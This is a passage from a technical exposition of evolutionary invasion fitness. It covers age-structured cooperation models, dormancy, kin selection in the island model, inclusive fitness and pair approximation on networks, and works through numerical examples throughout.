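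Averaging the growth rates that each year's matrix would give on its own does not give the mutants' long-term growth rate. Suppose mutants mature after one year, breed once and die. In odd years, 80% of juveniles survive and each adult leaves 1 offspring. In even years, 50% of juveniles survive and each adult leaves 1.3. The mutants would decline by 11% a year if every year were like the odd ones, and by 19% if every year were like the even ones. But juveniles from odd years breed in even years, so their line multiplies by 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 every two years, and the mutants invade at about 2% a year.

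The ordinary R0 doesn't work here because it doesn't account for when offspring are born. Mutants born at the start of an even year have a 50% chance of surviving to breed in an odd year. Each survivor then leaves only 1 offspring, so the mutant line halves every two years.

Reproductive values can still give the direction of selection, but they now vary through the cycle along with the class proportions. *Temperate phage evolve to integrate host stress and quorum signals* applies this idea to viruses that can lie dormant inside bacteria. Leaving dormancy releases B virus particles but ends the dormant infection. At any moment, selection favours leaving if B particles have a higher total reproductive value than one dormant virus. The strength of selection also depends on how common dormant viruses are at that moment. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment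 coverage* averages a similar selection gradient over a full cycle of drug treatment to predict how harmful a pathogen evolves to be.

This gradient is an approximation, and according to *How do fluctuating ecological dynamics impact the evolution of hosts and parasites?*, evolutionary stability and convergence stability still need separate numerical checks. The exact alternative for a regular cycle is the Floquet exponent, the mutant's average growth rate over one cycle.

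Even the exact growth rate may not identify the mutant most likely to establish itself. Smith and colleagues model an annual plant whose seeds can germinate or stay dormant, and germinating seeds leave no offspring in drought years. A type whose seeds all germinate grows fastest in good years, but the first drought wipes it out, so a type that keeps some seeds dormant has the highest long-run growth rate. In simulations with roughly 25 to 80 plants, selection based on actual invasion success led to even less germination than the growth rate predicted, because types that germinated more fluctuated more in number and were more likely to die out by chance.

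## Can age structure by itself protect or promote cooperation?

Age structure does not help cooperators if they reproduce and die on the same schedule as defectors, but it can protect them if they reproduce earlier. John and Müller showed this in *Age structure, replicator equation, and the prisoner's dilemma* (preprint 2022, journal version 2023) for a growing, well-mixed population that plays the donation game. Even in this model, cooperators cannot spread when they are rare, and they lose their protection if a mutation produces defectors that reproduce as early as they do.

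### Dividing payoffs by the mean age at reproduction

John and Müller give cooperators and defectors separate birth and death rates at every age. They assume that both types would grow at the same exponential rate λ if nobody interacted. Quite different life histories can meet this condition. For example, if λ is 1% a year and each type has all its offspring at a single age, a type that breeds at 20 needs an R0 of 1.22, while a type that breeds at 40 needs 1.49 to make up for the delay.

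A payoff of g from the game multiplies an individual's birth rate at every age by 1 + εg, where ε is small. This is a form of weak selection, the assumption that a trait barely changes survival or reproduction. If cooperators make up a share x of the population, their payoff is bx − c and the defectors' payoff is bx.

A full description of this population would need the number of individuals of each type at every age. John and Müller reduce it to the single number x by separating fast changes from slow ones. Each type settles into its own stable age distribution within a few generations, before selection has changed x much, because selection acts over times proportional to 1/ε. We can therefore treat both age distributions as settled and follow only x. New mutations arrive even more slowly than selection acts, as adaptive dynamics requires. John and Müller weight individuals by reproductive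 value to divide out population growth.

The Euler–Lotka equation shows how a payoff affects growth. Here l(a) is again survival to age a, and β(a) is the birth rate. If the payoff raises the growth rate from λ to λ + δ, then

1 = (1 + εg) ∫ e^(−(λ+δ)a) l(a) β(a) da ≈ (1 + εg)(1 − δA),

where A is the mean age at reproduction. Solving for δ gives δ ≈ εg/A. A 1% increase in births therefore adds twice as much to the yearly growth of a type that breeds at 20 as to that of a type that breeds at 40.

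Write A₁ for the cooperators' mean age at reproduction and A₂ for the defectors'. If we measure time in units of 1/ε, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(bx − c)/A₁ − bx/A₂].

This is the replicator equation with each payoff divided by a mean age. If the ages are equal, the benefit cancels and defectors win as usual.

### Established cooperators can resist, but rare ones cannot invade

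When cooperators are rare, x is close to zero and the bracket is −c/A₁. This is negative for any pair of ages, so rare cooperators never invade. They bear the cost of cooperation and receive almost no benefit, and reproducing earlier increases their loss per year.

When nearly everyone cooperates, the bracket is (b − c)/A₁ − b/A₂. Cooperators therefore resist defectors if

A₂ > A₁ b/(b − c).

Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, and cooperators reproduce at a mean age of 20. Cooperation is then stable only if defectors reproduce at a mean age above 30. If their mean age is 40, a defector among cooperators has a payoff of 3, or 3/40 = 0.075 per year. Cooperators have a payoff of only 2, but their generations are half as long, so they get 2/20 = 0.1 per year.

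Between these extremes, the two types grow equally fast when

x = cA₂/[b(A₂ − A₁)],

which is two thirds here. Above that share cooperators take over, and below it they disappear. Age structure can thus preserve cooperation that already exists, but something else has to bring cooperators to two thirds of the population.

The advantage that protects the cooperators is also very small. With ε = 0.01, rare defectors decline by only 0.00025 per year relative to the cooperators, so the defectors' share takes nearly 2,800 years to halve. If the defectors' growth rate without the game were higher by 0.0003 per year, they would invade. If the cooperators' growth rate without the game were higher by more than 0.0005 per year, they could invade even when rare, but because of a better life history rather than because they help. *Are the better cooperators dormant or quiescent?* (Sellinger, Müller and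 colleagues, 2019) shows for a closely related model that any fixed difference in these background growth rates decides the outcome once selection on the game is weak enough. The result therefore requires life histories that differ greatly in timing but have almost the same growth rate.

### When help varies in amount

John and Müller next let individuals provide different amounts of help. The benefit b that an individual provides is now the evolving trait, and we can use it as the measure of investment. Providing it costs C(b), and the individual reproduces at a mean age A(b). A rare mutant with trait y receives b from the residents and pays C(y), so its invasion fitness, leaving out the factor ε, is

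f(b, y) = (b − C(y))/A(y) − (b − C(b))/A(b).

Differentiating with respect to y and setting y = b shows that investment increases when

(C − b)A′ > C′A,

where the primes denote slopes with respect to b. If more helpful individuals reproduce earlier, A′ is negative. The left side is then the advantage of collecting the net payoff b − C sooner, and the right side is the extra cost of helping more.

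For example, let C = 0.1b² and A = 20 − kb, so each unit of help lowers the mean age at reproduction by k years. The condition becomes b > 10(4 − k)/k. With k = 3, investment increases only if it is already above 3.33, while with k = 5 it increases from any positive level.

| k | Resident's b | Mean age | (C − b)A′ | C′A | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 | Falls |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | Rises |
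| 5 | 1 | 15 | 4.5 | 3.0 | Rises |

A cannot keep falling in a straight line, since with k = 5 the mean age would reach zero at b = 4. Suppose instead that A = 10 + 10e^(−b/2). This also starts at 20 and initially falls by 5 years per unit of help, but it never drops below 10. Investment then rises only to about 0.6, a convergence stable and evolutionarily stable point where the mean age is 17.4. A strong link between helping and early reproduction can produce some cooperation, but the amount depends on how soon the link weakens.

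### Zero help remains uninvadable

Nobody in a population without help receives anything, so the invasion fitness of a mutant that provides y is

f(0, y) = −C(y)/A(y).

This is negative whenever help has a cost. Zero help is therefore evolutionarily stable with both k = 3 and k = 5, but it is convergence stable only with k = 3. Populations that start with a little help evolve back to zero with k = 3 and away from zero with k = 5.

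The second derivatives confirm this. At zero, M is −0.01 in both cases, while R is −0.005 with k = 3 and −0.015 with k = 5. Convergence stability requires M < R, which holds only with k = 3. With k = 5, zero help is a Garden of Eden, meaning that mutants can't invade it but gradual evolution doesn't lead to it.

John and Müller state this correctly in their formal result, where zero help is a "convergent unstable" stationary strategy. They are less clear in their discussion, where they call defection "an invadable strategy", which contradicts the formula, and then say that it can become "evolutionary unstable". The second term makes sense here only as Sellinger and colleagues use it, for a strategy that nearby populations evolve away from.

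For cooperation to begin in a population that provides no help, a chance event must occur before selection can favour helping. John and Müller suggest that random fluctuations in a finite population could provide it. A mutant with b = 0.1 has a cost of 0.001, which lowers its birth rate by one part in 100,000 if ε = 0.01. Drift can easily outweigh such a small disadvantage in all but very large populations. But the next increases in help must also be small. Near zero, with k = 5, a mutant that helps more than the residents can invade only if it provides less than about 1.5 times as much help as they do.

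The cost function in this example also gives the first small amount of help almost no cost, because C′ is zero at b = 0. If C = b/3 instead, populations with little help always return to zero. With k = 5, investment then grows only if it starts above 1.33. Sellinger and colleagues suggest that some bacteria may keep the initial cost near zero by making a shared product only when a resource that the product does not require limits their growth.

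### The link between helping and early reproduction

So far, every defector has reproduced later than the cooperators. Suppose instead that a mutation stops a cooperator from helping but doesn't change its life history. The mutant still reproduces at a mean age of 20, so with the earlier numbers its payoff per year is 3/20 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 for the cooperators, and it invades. Cooperators are therefore safe only from defectors that reproduce later than they do.

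The graded model has the same weakness. If help and the age at reproduction can change independently, the selection gradient on help is −C′/A, which is never positive. Selection can still favour early reproduction, but help no longer increases as a result. A looser genetic link, in which mutations that increase help usually also lower the age at reproduction, may raise help for a while. But any mutant that helps less and reproduces at the same age can invade, so cooperation lasts only as long as no such mutant arises.

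John and Müller acknowledge that their mechanism needs a strong coupling, for example through pleiotropy (the same genes affecting several traits). They argue that such a coupling cannot be excluded, since successful reproduction in higher animals is a cooperative task. This is weak support, because help between parents mostly benefits their own offspring, whereas the model spreads the benefit over the entire population. The coupling could also make cooperation harder to maintain, because helpers that postpone their own breeding would have a higher mean age at reproduction than defectors.

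Direct evidence is lacking. In *Life-History traits and the replicator equation*, Müller and Tellier (2021) discuss a similar link between cooperation and dormancy. They know of no set of genes shown to affect both traits, and of no data on a trade-off between them. They propose measuring how well plants cooperate with each other or with soil fungi, and comparing this with how fast their seeds germinate.

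### Growing and crowded populations

John and Müller's population grows exponentially, which no population can do for long. Whether their result survives crowding depends on what crowding does.

If crowding adds the same amount to the death rate at every age, the condition for cooperators to resist invasion doesn't change. A steady population with an extra death rate of λ has the same age distribution, and so the same mean ages, as an uncrowded population growing at rate λ, because the extra deaths reduce the share of older individuals just as growth does.

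If crowding lowers all birth rates by the same factor, the life histories from the start of this section no longer do equally well, because R0 is 1.22 for cooperators and 1.49 for defectors. When crowding has reduced the defectors' R0 to 1, the cooperators' R0 is only 0.82, and they decline by 1% a year. This decline is 40 times as large as the advantage of 0.00025 that protected them before. John and Müller anticipate this problem and conjecture that a theory for populations of constant size would need types with equal R0 instead of equal growth rates.

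Equal R0 is not enough to preserve the protection, however. In a settled population of cooperators, everyone has a payoff of 2, so crowding must exactly cancel the births gained from that payoff. A defector has a payoff of 3 but suffers the same reduction, so its R0 is above 1. It therefore invades whatever its mean age at reproduction, though it spreads more slowly if it breeds late.

Argasinski and Broom (2021), in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations*, use a more detailed framework than John and Müller, who simplified its ideas. It follows many age classes, does not require weak selection, and includes a lottery in which newborns compete for nest sites. If every newborn has the same chance, the lottery reduces all types' surviving births by the same factor. The argument from R0 then applies, and a difference in mean age cannot keep defectors out.

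### Resting bacteria and buried seeds

Dormancy provides another test, since it also changes when individuals reproduce. Sellinger and colleagues studied two forms of it in growing populations. In quiescence, an active individual becomes inactive for a time, as when some bacteria enter a state in which antibiotics hardly harm them. In a seed bank, offspring start out dormant and become active when they germinate.

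As in John and Müller's model, rare cooperators never invade, but established ones can resist defectors if the two types' resting times differ enough. The required differences appear to conflict, since cooperating bacteria must rest longer than defectors, while the seeds of cooperating plants must germinate sooner.

Both requirements follow from the rule about mean age if the two types have the same basic birth rate. For example, suppose bacteria of both types divide at rate 1 when active and die at rate 0.1 whether active or quiescent. If cooperators become quiescent at rate 1.2 and wake at rate 0.1, while defectors become quiescent at rate 4.8 and wake at rate 1, both types grow in number at rate 0.1.

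Cooperators rest for longer but less often, and many die before they wake. Births after a long rest also contribute less in a growing population. The cooperators' mean age at reproduction is therefore 2.33, compared with 4.33 for defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators resist defectors because 4.33 is more than 1.5 times 2.33. The connection is more obvious for seeds, since faster germination makes reproduction earlier.

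Müller and Tellier then repeated the analysis with populations of constant size. Quiescence no longer helped, and cooperators always died out. In one version, a newborn immediately replaces every individual that dies, so all types compete for the same limited number of births. The result agrees with the argument from R0 above.

Seed banks could still protect cooperation, but in a different way. Here the number of plants above ground is fixed, and a seed can germinate only when a plant dies. An extra seed is worth more if it can survive a long wait for a gap, so the model in effect divides each type's payoff by the death rate of its seeds. In Müller and Tellier's example, b = 2 and c = 1, and cooperators' seeds die at a rate of 0.1 while defectors' seeds die at a rate of 1. Among cooperators, a cooperator then gets (2 − 1)/0.1 = 10 and a defector gets 2/1 = 2. Cooperation is therefore stable,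 although cooperators must start above a share of about 56%.

A sign error in Müller and Tellier's expression for seed production led them to conclude that cooperation in this model is associated with less dormancy. By their own condition for equal fitness, the cooperators in the example produce fewer seeds than the defectors, and the seeds that germinate have been dormant longer. The mean age at reproduction is 1.91 for cooperators and 1.5 for defectors, the reverse of what John and Müller's rule requires. Early reproduction therefore does not always protect cooperation, because the advantage depends on the stage of life at which crowding acts.

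These models also assume that dormancy has no advantage of its own. In *The interplay of selection and dormancy in a Moran model*, Blath, Le Duigou and Tóbiás (2026) drop this assumption and study a population of constant size in which one type has a reproductive advantage and the other can avoid being replaced by temporarily becoming dormant. The type that can become dormant can invade, and under suitable conditions it takes over. A cooperator with this ability might also spread, but that would be evidence for the advantage of dormancy, not the value of helping.

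### Help that depends on age

John and Müller's payoffs change birth rates by the same proportion at every age. In reality, helping may be most costly for young adults or most useful to the very young. If a payoff changes births only at certain ages, its effect on growth is proportional to the share of births at those ages, with births weighted as in the Euler–Lotka equation. Suppose both types have half of their weighted births at 20 and half at 40, and helping reduces only the later ones. The cost of helping is then half what it would be if births fell by the same proportion at both ages, but defectors still win because both types receive the same benefit.

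John and Müller also consider payoffs that lower death rates, and divide these payoffs by an average lifespan. When birth and death rates vary with age, the formula in their preprint should weight each prevented death by the reproductive value of the individual saved. It counts all prevented deaths equally, but saving an individual that can no longer reproduce adds nothing to growth in this model.

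The benefit no longer cancels out if individuals choose whom to help by age and the two types differ in their mix of ages. *Modeling evolutionary games in populations with demographic structure* (Li, Giaimo and colleagues, 2015) analyses games in which players are either young or old. A player's behaviour may depend on its own stage, its partner's stage, or whether the two match. Each type has a fixed proportion of young individuals, and payoffs affect growth directly, without division by a mean age.

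In the donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that cooperators help only young partners, and that 80% of cooperators but only 50% of defectors are young. In a population of cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6, while a rare defector averages 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The defector cannot invade because it is less often young enough to receive help. Rare cooperators still cannot invade a population of defectors, where they average −0.5. A defector that was young as often as cooperators are would average 2.4 and invade, so this protection also depends on a link between behaviour and life history.

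Li and colleagues concentrate on games in which two behaviours can coexist. In one, players contest a resource, and a fight costs three times what the resource is worth. Without life stages, a third of behaviour is aggressive at equilibrium. If players react to their partner's stage, and 30% of the always-aggressive type are young compared with 50% of the other types, the aggressive share rises to about 39%. If players react only to their own stage, it stays at a third, even if the types differ in their proportions of young. Stage structure can therefore change how much aggression persists, but in this example the effect is an increase.

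Other models show that population structure generally modifies payoffs under weak selection. Lessard and Soares (2018), in *Frequency-dependent growth in class-structured populations*, derive a continuous-time equation for any finite number of classes. John and Müller regard their findings as similar but easier to interpret. Lessard (2024), in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, similarly finds that a population divided into local groups behaves like a well-mixed one if migration is strong, with effective payoffs that depend on reproductive values.

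### Ageing players on a lattice

Age structure often looks more favourable to cooperation in computer simulations, but most of these also place players on a grid. Szolnoki, Perc and colleagues (2009) simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. Cooperation increased substantially when players had different, fixed ages. Letting players grow older and die could reduce cooperation, but increased it if a player that passed on its strategy produced a newborn in the neighbouring site.

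In *Cooperation in a generalized age-structured spatial game*, Souza, Silva and colleagues (2019) made the payoff from each round depend on the player's age. The outcome varied strongly with how payoffs changed over a lifetime, and cooperators dominated the population under some patterns.

Such results cannot show that age differences are enough to support cooperation without the lattice. Suppose we multiply every payoff by an age-dependent factor, with average m, in a well-mixed population where cooperators and defectors have the same age distribution. Cooperators then average m(bx − c) and defectors mbx, so defectors remain ahead by mc whatever the pattern of ageing. On a lattice, an older player with a large payoff can influence its neighbours more than they influence it, and they may come to share its strategy. Age then changes who imitates whom within a neighbourhood, an effect that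 a well-mixed population does not have.

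## How is the test done when groups contain relatives?

When few offspring leave home, small groups bring individuals of the same type together, as lattices do, but groups are easier to analyse. A mutant type may be one in a million in the whole population and still make up half of a group. We then can't test the mutant type by working out how a single mutant does among residents, because many mutants live with other mutants.

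The standard setting is the island model, which has a very large number of groups, each with n adults. Each adult produces many juveniles and then dies. A fraction m of the juveniles disperse to randomly chosen groups. Then, in each group, n randomly chosen juveniles become the next adults.

In an example with groups of two and m = 0.2, residents give no help and have a fecundity of 1, where one unit stands for a large number of juveniles. Each unit that an individual invests lowers its own fecundity by 1 and raises its groupmate's by 3. A mutant that invests 0.1 has a fecundity of 0.9 if it lives with a resident, whose fecundity rises to 1.3. Two mutants living together have a fecundity of 1.2 each.

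In the mixed group, 0.72 units of mutant juveniles stay at home, where they compete with 1.04 units of resident juveniles and 0.4 units of immigrants. The mutants are a third of the total, so on average they win a third of the group's two places, or 0.667. The 0.18 units that disperse win another 0.18 places elsewhere, for a total of 0.847. The same calculation gives 1.068 for a mutant that lives with another mutant. Over a few generations, the proportions of groups with one and two mutants stabilize, much as the proportions of juveniles and adults did in the age-structured models.

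| Mutant's groupmate | Mutant's fecundity | Offspring that become adults | Share of mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.9 | 0.847 | 54% |
| Mutant | 1.2 | 1.068 | 46% |

Mutants have an average of 0.948 offspring that become adults, so they decline by about 5% per generation. A test that placed the mutant only among residents would have predicted a decline of 15%.

Lehmann, Mullon and colleagues (2016), in *Invasion fitness, inclusive fitness, and reproductive numbers in heterogeneous populations*, call this average lineage fitness. The lineage is the first mutant and all its descendants, and lineage fitness is the expected number of successful offspring of a randomly chosen member. They prove that lineage fitness equals the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries give the expected number of groups with j mutants that a group with i mutants produces in one generation. The logarithm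 of this eigenvalue is the invasion fitness, as with age classes. The proof covers groups that differ in size and quality and change over time, but not environmental changes that affect every group at once.

### From one dispersal to the next

The matrix needs a row for every possible number of mutants in a group, so it grows with group size. R0 is no easier to calculate, because an individual can be born into many different mixtures of mutants and residents. Metz and Gyllenberg (1999), in *How Should We Define Fitness in Structured Metapopulation Models?*, avoid this problem by following a line of descent from one dispersal to the next. This works because all dispersers are in the same situation.

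Metapopulation fitness, or Rm, is the expected number of new dispersers produced by the local colony that one disperser founds. A disperser that dies before founding a colony contributes zero to this average. In the example, a mutant's descendants stay in its new group for about three generations on average and send out 0.77 successful emigrants, compared with exactly 1 for residents. This value is further below 1 than the lineage fitness of 0.948 because Rm measures change over the lifetime of a colony, while lineage fitness measures it over one generation.

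Lehmann and colleagues prove that Rm and lineage fitness are always on the same side of 1, so either can be used to test whether a mutant can invade. The simple version of Rm assumes that individuals disperse independently. When a mammal group or an insect colony splits, several relatives move together, so the calculation must start from the usual mixture of founding groups rather than a single founder, and divide the number of emigrants by the number of founders. Metz and Gyllenberg also require the resident population to be at equilibrium.

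Rm sometimes gives an answer with little calculation. Suppose newborns in very large groups can sense how crowded their group is. A newborn should stay if its descendants at home will send out more than one disperser on average, and leave if they will send out fewer. Metz and Gyllenberg show that all newborns should therefore stay until the group is so crowded that the birth rate has fallen to the death rate plus the rate of catastrophes that wipe out whole groups, and all should leave above that density.

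### Relatedness in the selection gradient

For small mutations we don't need the whole matrix. Write w(z₁, z₂) for the number of successful offspring of an individual that invests z₁ while its groupmates invest z₂ on average. If a mutation raises investment by a small amount h, its carrier invests h more. Each groupmate also invests h more if it carries the mutation, which has probability r. The selection gradient is therefore

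D = ∂w/∂z₁ + r ∂w/∂z₂.

The first term is the direct effect of an individual's own investment on its fitness, and the second is the effect of its groupmates' investment, weighted by relatedness. Because the mutant is rare in the whole population, a random stranger almost never carries it, so relatedness is the chance that a mutant's groupmate also carries it.

If we write the direct effect as −C and the groupmates' effect as B, investment increases when rB > C. This is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. Avila and Mullon describe the selection gradient as Hamilton's rule in gradient form.

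We can work out r by tracing two groupmates back one generation. They can share a recent local ancestor only if neither of them dispersed, which has probability (1 − m)². They then have the same parent with probability 1/n. Otherwise their parents were two different groupmates, who were related with probability r. So

r = (1 − m)²[1/n + (n − 1)r/n], which gives r = (1 − m)²/[n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²].

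With n = 2 and m = 0.2, r is 0.471 for a mutation that has no effect on reproduction. The helping mutants in the table had a mutant groupmate slightly less often, 45.8% of the time. We can ignore this difference when calculating the gradient, because the change in relatedness and the effect of a groupmate's extra help are each proportional to h, so their product is proportional to h².

### Why competition cancels the benefit

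Putting the fecundity costs and benefits straight into Hamilton's rule gives the wrong prediction here. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.471, rb is 1.41, which exceeds c and implies that helping should spread. The mutants in the table do have more juveniles than residents, with an average fecundity of 1.037 against 1, but they decline because many of the extra juveniles stay at home and compete with other mutants.

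Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that, in the island model with non-overlapping generations, this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping. Suppose one individual starts to invest a little in a population where no one helps. For each unit it invests, its own fecundity falls by c and its groupmates' combined fecundity rises by b, so the group produces b − c more juveniles. A fraction 1 − m of these juveniles stay in the group. A fraction 1 − m of the places they take would otherwise have gone to juveniles born in the same group, and the rest to immigrants. Juveniles born in the group therefore lose (1 − m)²(b − c) places.

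The parent of a displaced juvenile is the helper itself with probability 1/n and one of its groupmates otherwise, so it carries the mutation with probability 1/n + (n − 1)r/n. Multiplied by (1 − m)², this probability is exactly r, by the equation for relatedness above. The mutants therefore lose r(b − c) places through competition, and the selection gradient is

D = −c + rb − r(b − c) = −(1 − r)c.

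The benefit has disappeared. In groups of two with b = 3 and c = 1, the gradient is negative at every rate of dispersal:

| Dispersal m | Relatedness r | rb − c | Selection gradient D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.47 | −0.18 |

Staying at home makes groupmates more closely related, but it also makes them compete more with each other, and the two effects grow together. Selection against helping weakens as relatedness rises but never reverses. The values in the last column do not depend on b.

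Hamilton's rule still holds here if C and B are measured in offspring that become adults. At m = 0.2, C is 1.64 and B is 2.36, so rB is 1.11, which is less than C. In the first section's donation game, where half of all encounters were between individuals of the same type, cooperation invaded because the calculation included payoffs but not where the offspring would compete.

The cancellation holds even when groups are not all alike. Parvinen, Ohtsuki and Wakano (2018), in *Spatial heterogeneity and evolution of fecundity-affecting traits*, let groups differ in size and in how investment affects fecundity. The gradient is then the effect of an individual's investment on its own fecundity, as a weighted average over the kinds of group. It does not include effects on groupmates' fecundity, so costly help that benefits only others still cannot evolve. Overlapping generations can change this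 result, as a later section explains.

Investment can still evolve if the investor gets enough back. When all groups are alike, the direction of evolution is the same as in a well-mixed population. For example, if groups of two play the continuous snowdrift game, the population still evolves to an investment of 0.6 in both the stable game and the splitting game, however few juveniles disperse.

### Whether the population then splits

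Relatives can change what happens once the population reaches 0.6. In a well-mixed population, the splitting game has a branching point there because diminishing returns are too weak to keep a lone mutant from spreading. In small groups, a mutant's partner is often a mutant too, so both invest more or both invest less, and diminishing returns have a stronger effect.

The formula that Parvinen and colleagues derive for the second derivative shows how much this matters. If payoffs have only a small effect on fecundity, then for the splitting game in groups of two, M has the sign of

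0.4 − 2.8(1 − d)²,

where d is the fraction of adults that are immigrants. It is the same as m if every disperser survives the journey. The 0.4 is the value of M in a well-mixed population, and −2.8 measures how much one partner's extra investment reduces the return on the other's. The population splits only if more than about 62% of adults are immigrants. With fewer immigrants, the same costs and benefits leave everyone investing 0.6.

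As d approaches zero, the expression approaches −2.4, the slope of the selection gradient in the splitting game. Almost every mutant then lives only with other mutants, so a mutation has the same effect within its group as a change in the whole population would. That slope must be negative for the population to reach the singular strategy. This explains why branching is impossible at very low dispersal when all groups are alike, as Parvinen and colleagues had found earlier.

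The exact value of M is harder to calculate. It depends on effects proportional to h², so we can no longer ignore the change in relatedness. Ohtsuki, Rueffler and colleagues, in *The components of directional and disruptive selection in heterogeneous group-structured populations*, divide M into three parts:

- how fitness curves as an individual and its groupmates change their traits
- how the mutation changes the kinds of group its carriers live in
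- how the mutation changes the chance that groupmates also carry it

In groups of three or more, the first part also requires knowing the chance that two groupmates both carry the mutation. But when all groups are alike, six linear equations are enough for groups of any size.

In the splitting game, the change in relatedness works slightly against branching. A mutant that invests more raises the fecundity of its resident groupmates, whose offspring then crowd out some of its own. So the more a mutant invests, the fewer mutant groupmates it has. If fecundity is 1 plus the payoff, so that payoffs matter a great deal, this effect raises the fraction of immigrants required for branching only from about 62% to 63%. Ohtsuki and colleagues credit Ajar in 2003, Wakano and Lehmann in 2014, and Mullon, Keller and Lehmann in 2016 with showing that selection alters relatedness and that this weakens the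 tendency to split when dispersal is limited.

The change in relatedness can also promote branching. Avila and Mullon give an example in which individuals that invest more in a common good are less likely to disperse, perhaps because both activities draw on the same resources. As a result, mutants that help more live with other mutants more often, and more of their help goes to those mutants. The population splits into cooperators that stay at home and defectors that disperse.

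Differences between groups can have a similar effect. Parvinen and colleagues analyse a public goods game with two kinds of group. In one version, groups of four and groups of nine share the same benefit function, so an investor gives up 1 for the first unit invested and gets back 1.5 in a small group but only 0.67 in a large one. The population never branches if every juvenile disperses, but it can if some stay at home, because lines of cooperators can then build up in groups where investing is profitable and lines of defectors in the others. In one example, branching occurs when the groups where investing is profitable make up between about 64% and 88% of the total. Below that range investment evolves to zero, and above it a population that starts with a single type keeps a single type.

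### Does inclusive fitness add anything?

Inclusive fitness, another of Hamilton's ideas, adds the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring to the effect on others' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Biologists have long argued about whether this is the best way to understand evolution. Lehmann and colleagues prove that, in their model, inclusive fitness exactly equals invasion fitness measured as a growth factor, even when mutations have large effects. The equality depends on defining the cost and benefit as the coefficients of the straight line that best predicts a mutant's number of offspring from the fraction of its groupmates that are mutants.

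For the mutants in the table, the cost is 1 − 0.847 = 0.153 and the benefit of a mutant groupmate is 1.068 − 0.847 = 0.221. Inclusive fitness is therefore

1 − 0.153 + 0.458 × 0.221 = 0.948,

the same as lineage fitness. But we needed the matrix to find the relatedness of 0.458, and the matrix had already given us 0.948. For a mutation of this size, inclusive fitness explains the result but doesn't help us to predict it. Lehmann and colleagues accept this. They write that the costs and benefits may be very hard to evaluate and do not make the calculation easier, but can help with interpretation, for instance in defining altruism.

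For small mutations, however, the selection gradient requires only the relatedness of a mutation without effect, which one short equation gave us. Avila and Mullon add that biologists can estimate relatedness in wild populations from genetic markers that are not under selection. Lineage fitness requires only the average number of offspring in a representative sample of mutants, so we don't need to separate costs from benefits. Lehmann and colleagues recommend the relatedness formula for finding the direction of evolution, a reproductive number such as Rm for testing whether a population splits, and the full matrix when the exact probability of extinction matters.

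Another objection is that costs, benefits and relatedness are only one way to divide up the same number. Van Cleve shows that we can also divide it into selection between groups and selection within groups. In the example, groups with more mutants leave more offspring, which contributes +0.049, but mutants leave fewer offspring than residents in the same group, which contributes −0.101. The sum is −0.052, the same decline as before. Van Cleve concludes that a single invasion analysis can answer questions about both kin selection and group selection. If so, a correct prediction from one approach is not evidence against the other.

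The equality also has limits. Taylor notes in *Inclusive fitness in finite populations* that when individuals can be in different states, inclusive fitness generally misses part of the effect of selection unless offspring are weighted by their reproductive value. Even with this weighting, it can fail in finite populations under certain rules about who dies and who replaces them. The proof by Lehmann and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes infinitely many groups.

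## What happens when individuals interact only with their neighbours?

On a network, individuals have overlapping sets of neighbours instead of the separate groups of the island model. Costly help that benefits only others can spread on a network, depending on how individuals replace each other. Hauert (2006), in *Social Dilemmas*, describes two common rules. Under death-birth replacement, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with a higher payoff giving a better chance of winning. Under birth-death replacement, individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. In a large well-mixed population, the two rules are equivalent.

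### Counting neighbouring pairs

An exact invasion test on a network would have to follow every possible arrangement of mutants. Pair approximation tracks only how often each combination of two types occurs among neighbours. It works best on networks where an individual's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other, and it can be noticeably biased when individuals also differ in age, as the next section explains.

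*The Adaptive Dynamics of Altruism in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann, 2003) divides an invasion into three phases. In the first, a single mutant either dies out or leaves a small cluster, and the mix of types around each mutant settles. A helper needs luck to get through this phase because at first it has no other helpers around it. In the second phase, while the mutants are still rare in the whole population, they increase or decrease at a steady rate, which is their invasion fitness. If this rate is positive, they displace the residents in the third phase.

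To find the settled mix, let q be the chance that a mutant's neighbour is also a mutant, and give everyone k neighbours. When a mutant's offspring takes over a resident's site, it adds one pair of neighbouring mutants, itself and its parent. When a resident's offspring takes over a mutant's site, its parent is one of the site's k neighbours, and each of the other k − 1 is a mutant with probability q, so (k − 1)q pairs are lost on average. If mutants and residents have almost the same payoff, they take over each other's sites equally often, so the number of pairs is steady when (k − 1)q = 1. This gives q = 1/(k − 1), the value in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*.

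With four neighbours, q is 1/3. Suppose mutants help in the donation game, residents do not, and payoffs are averages over an individual's neighbours. A mutant then gets b/3 − c. Under death-birth replacement, it competes for a neighbouring site with that site's three other neighbours. Each of these is a mutant with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If we include the mutant itself, a third of the four contenders are mutants, so the average contender pays c/3. The same reasoning one step further out shows that a sixth of the contenders' neighbours are mutants, so the average contender receives b/6. The mutants' growth rate is proportional to the difference between the two payoffs:

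(b/3 − c) − (b/6 − c/3) = b/6 − 2c/3.

Helping invades if b is more than 4c, or more than kc for any larger number of neighbours k.

Under birth-death replacement, a mutant competes with its immediate neighbours, because it loses its site to them. A third of these neighbours are mutants, and so are a third of their neighbours, so their average payoff is b/3 − c/3. The mutant's own payoff is b/3 − c. The benefit cancels in the difference, which gives a growth rate of −2c/3. This equals the island model's −(1 − r)c when relatedness r is 1/3. Hauert's website EvoLudo explains that cooperators under this rule help their competitors.

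### A coefficient for the network

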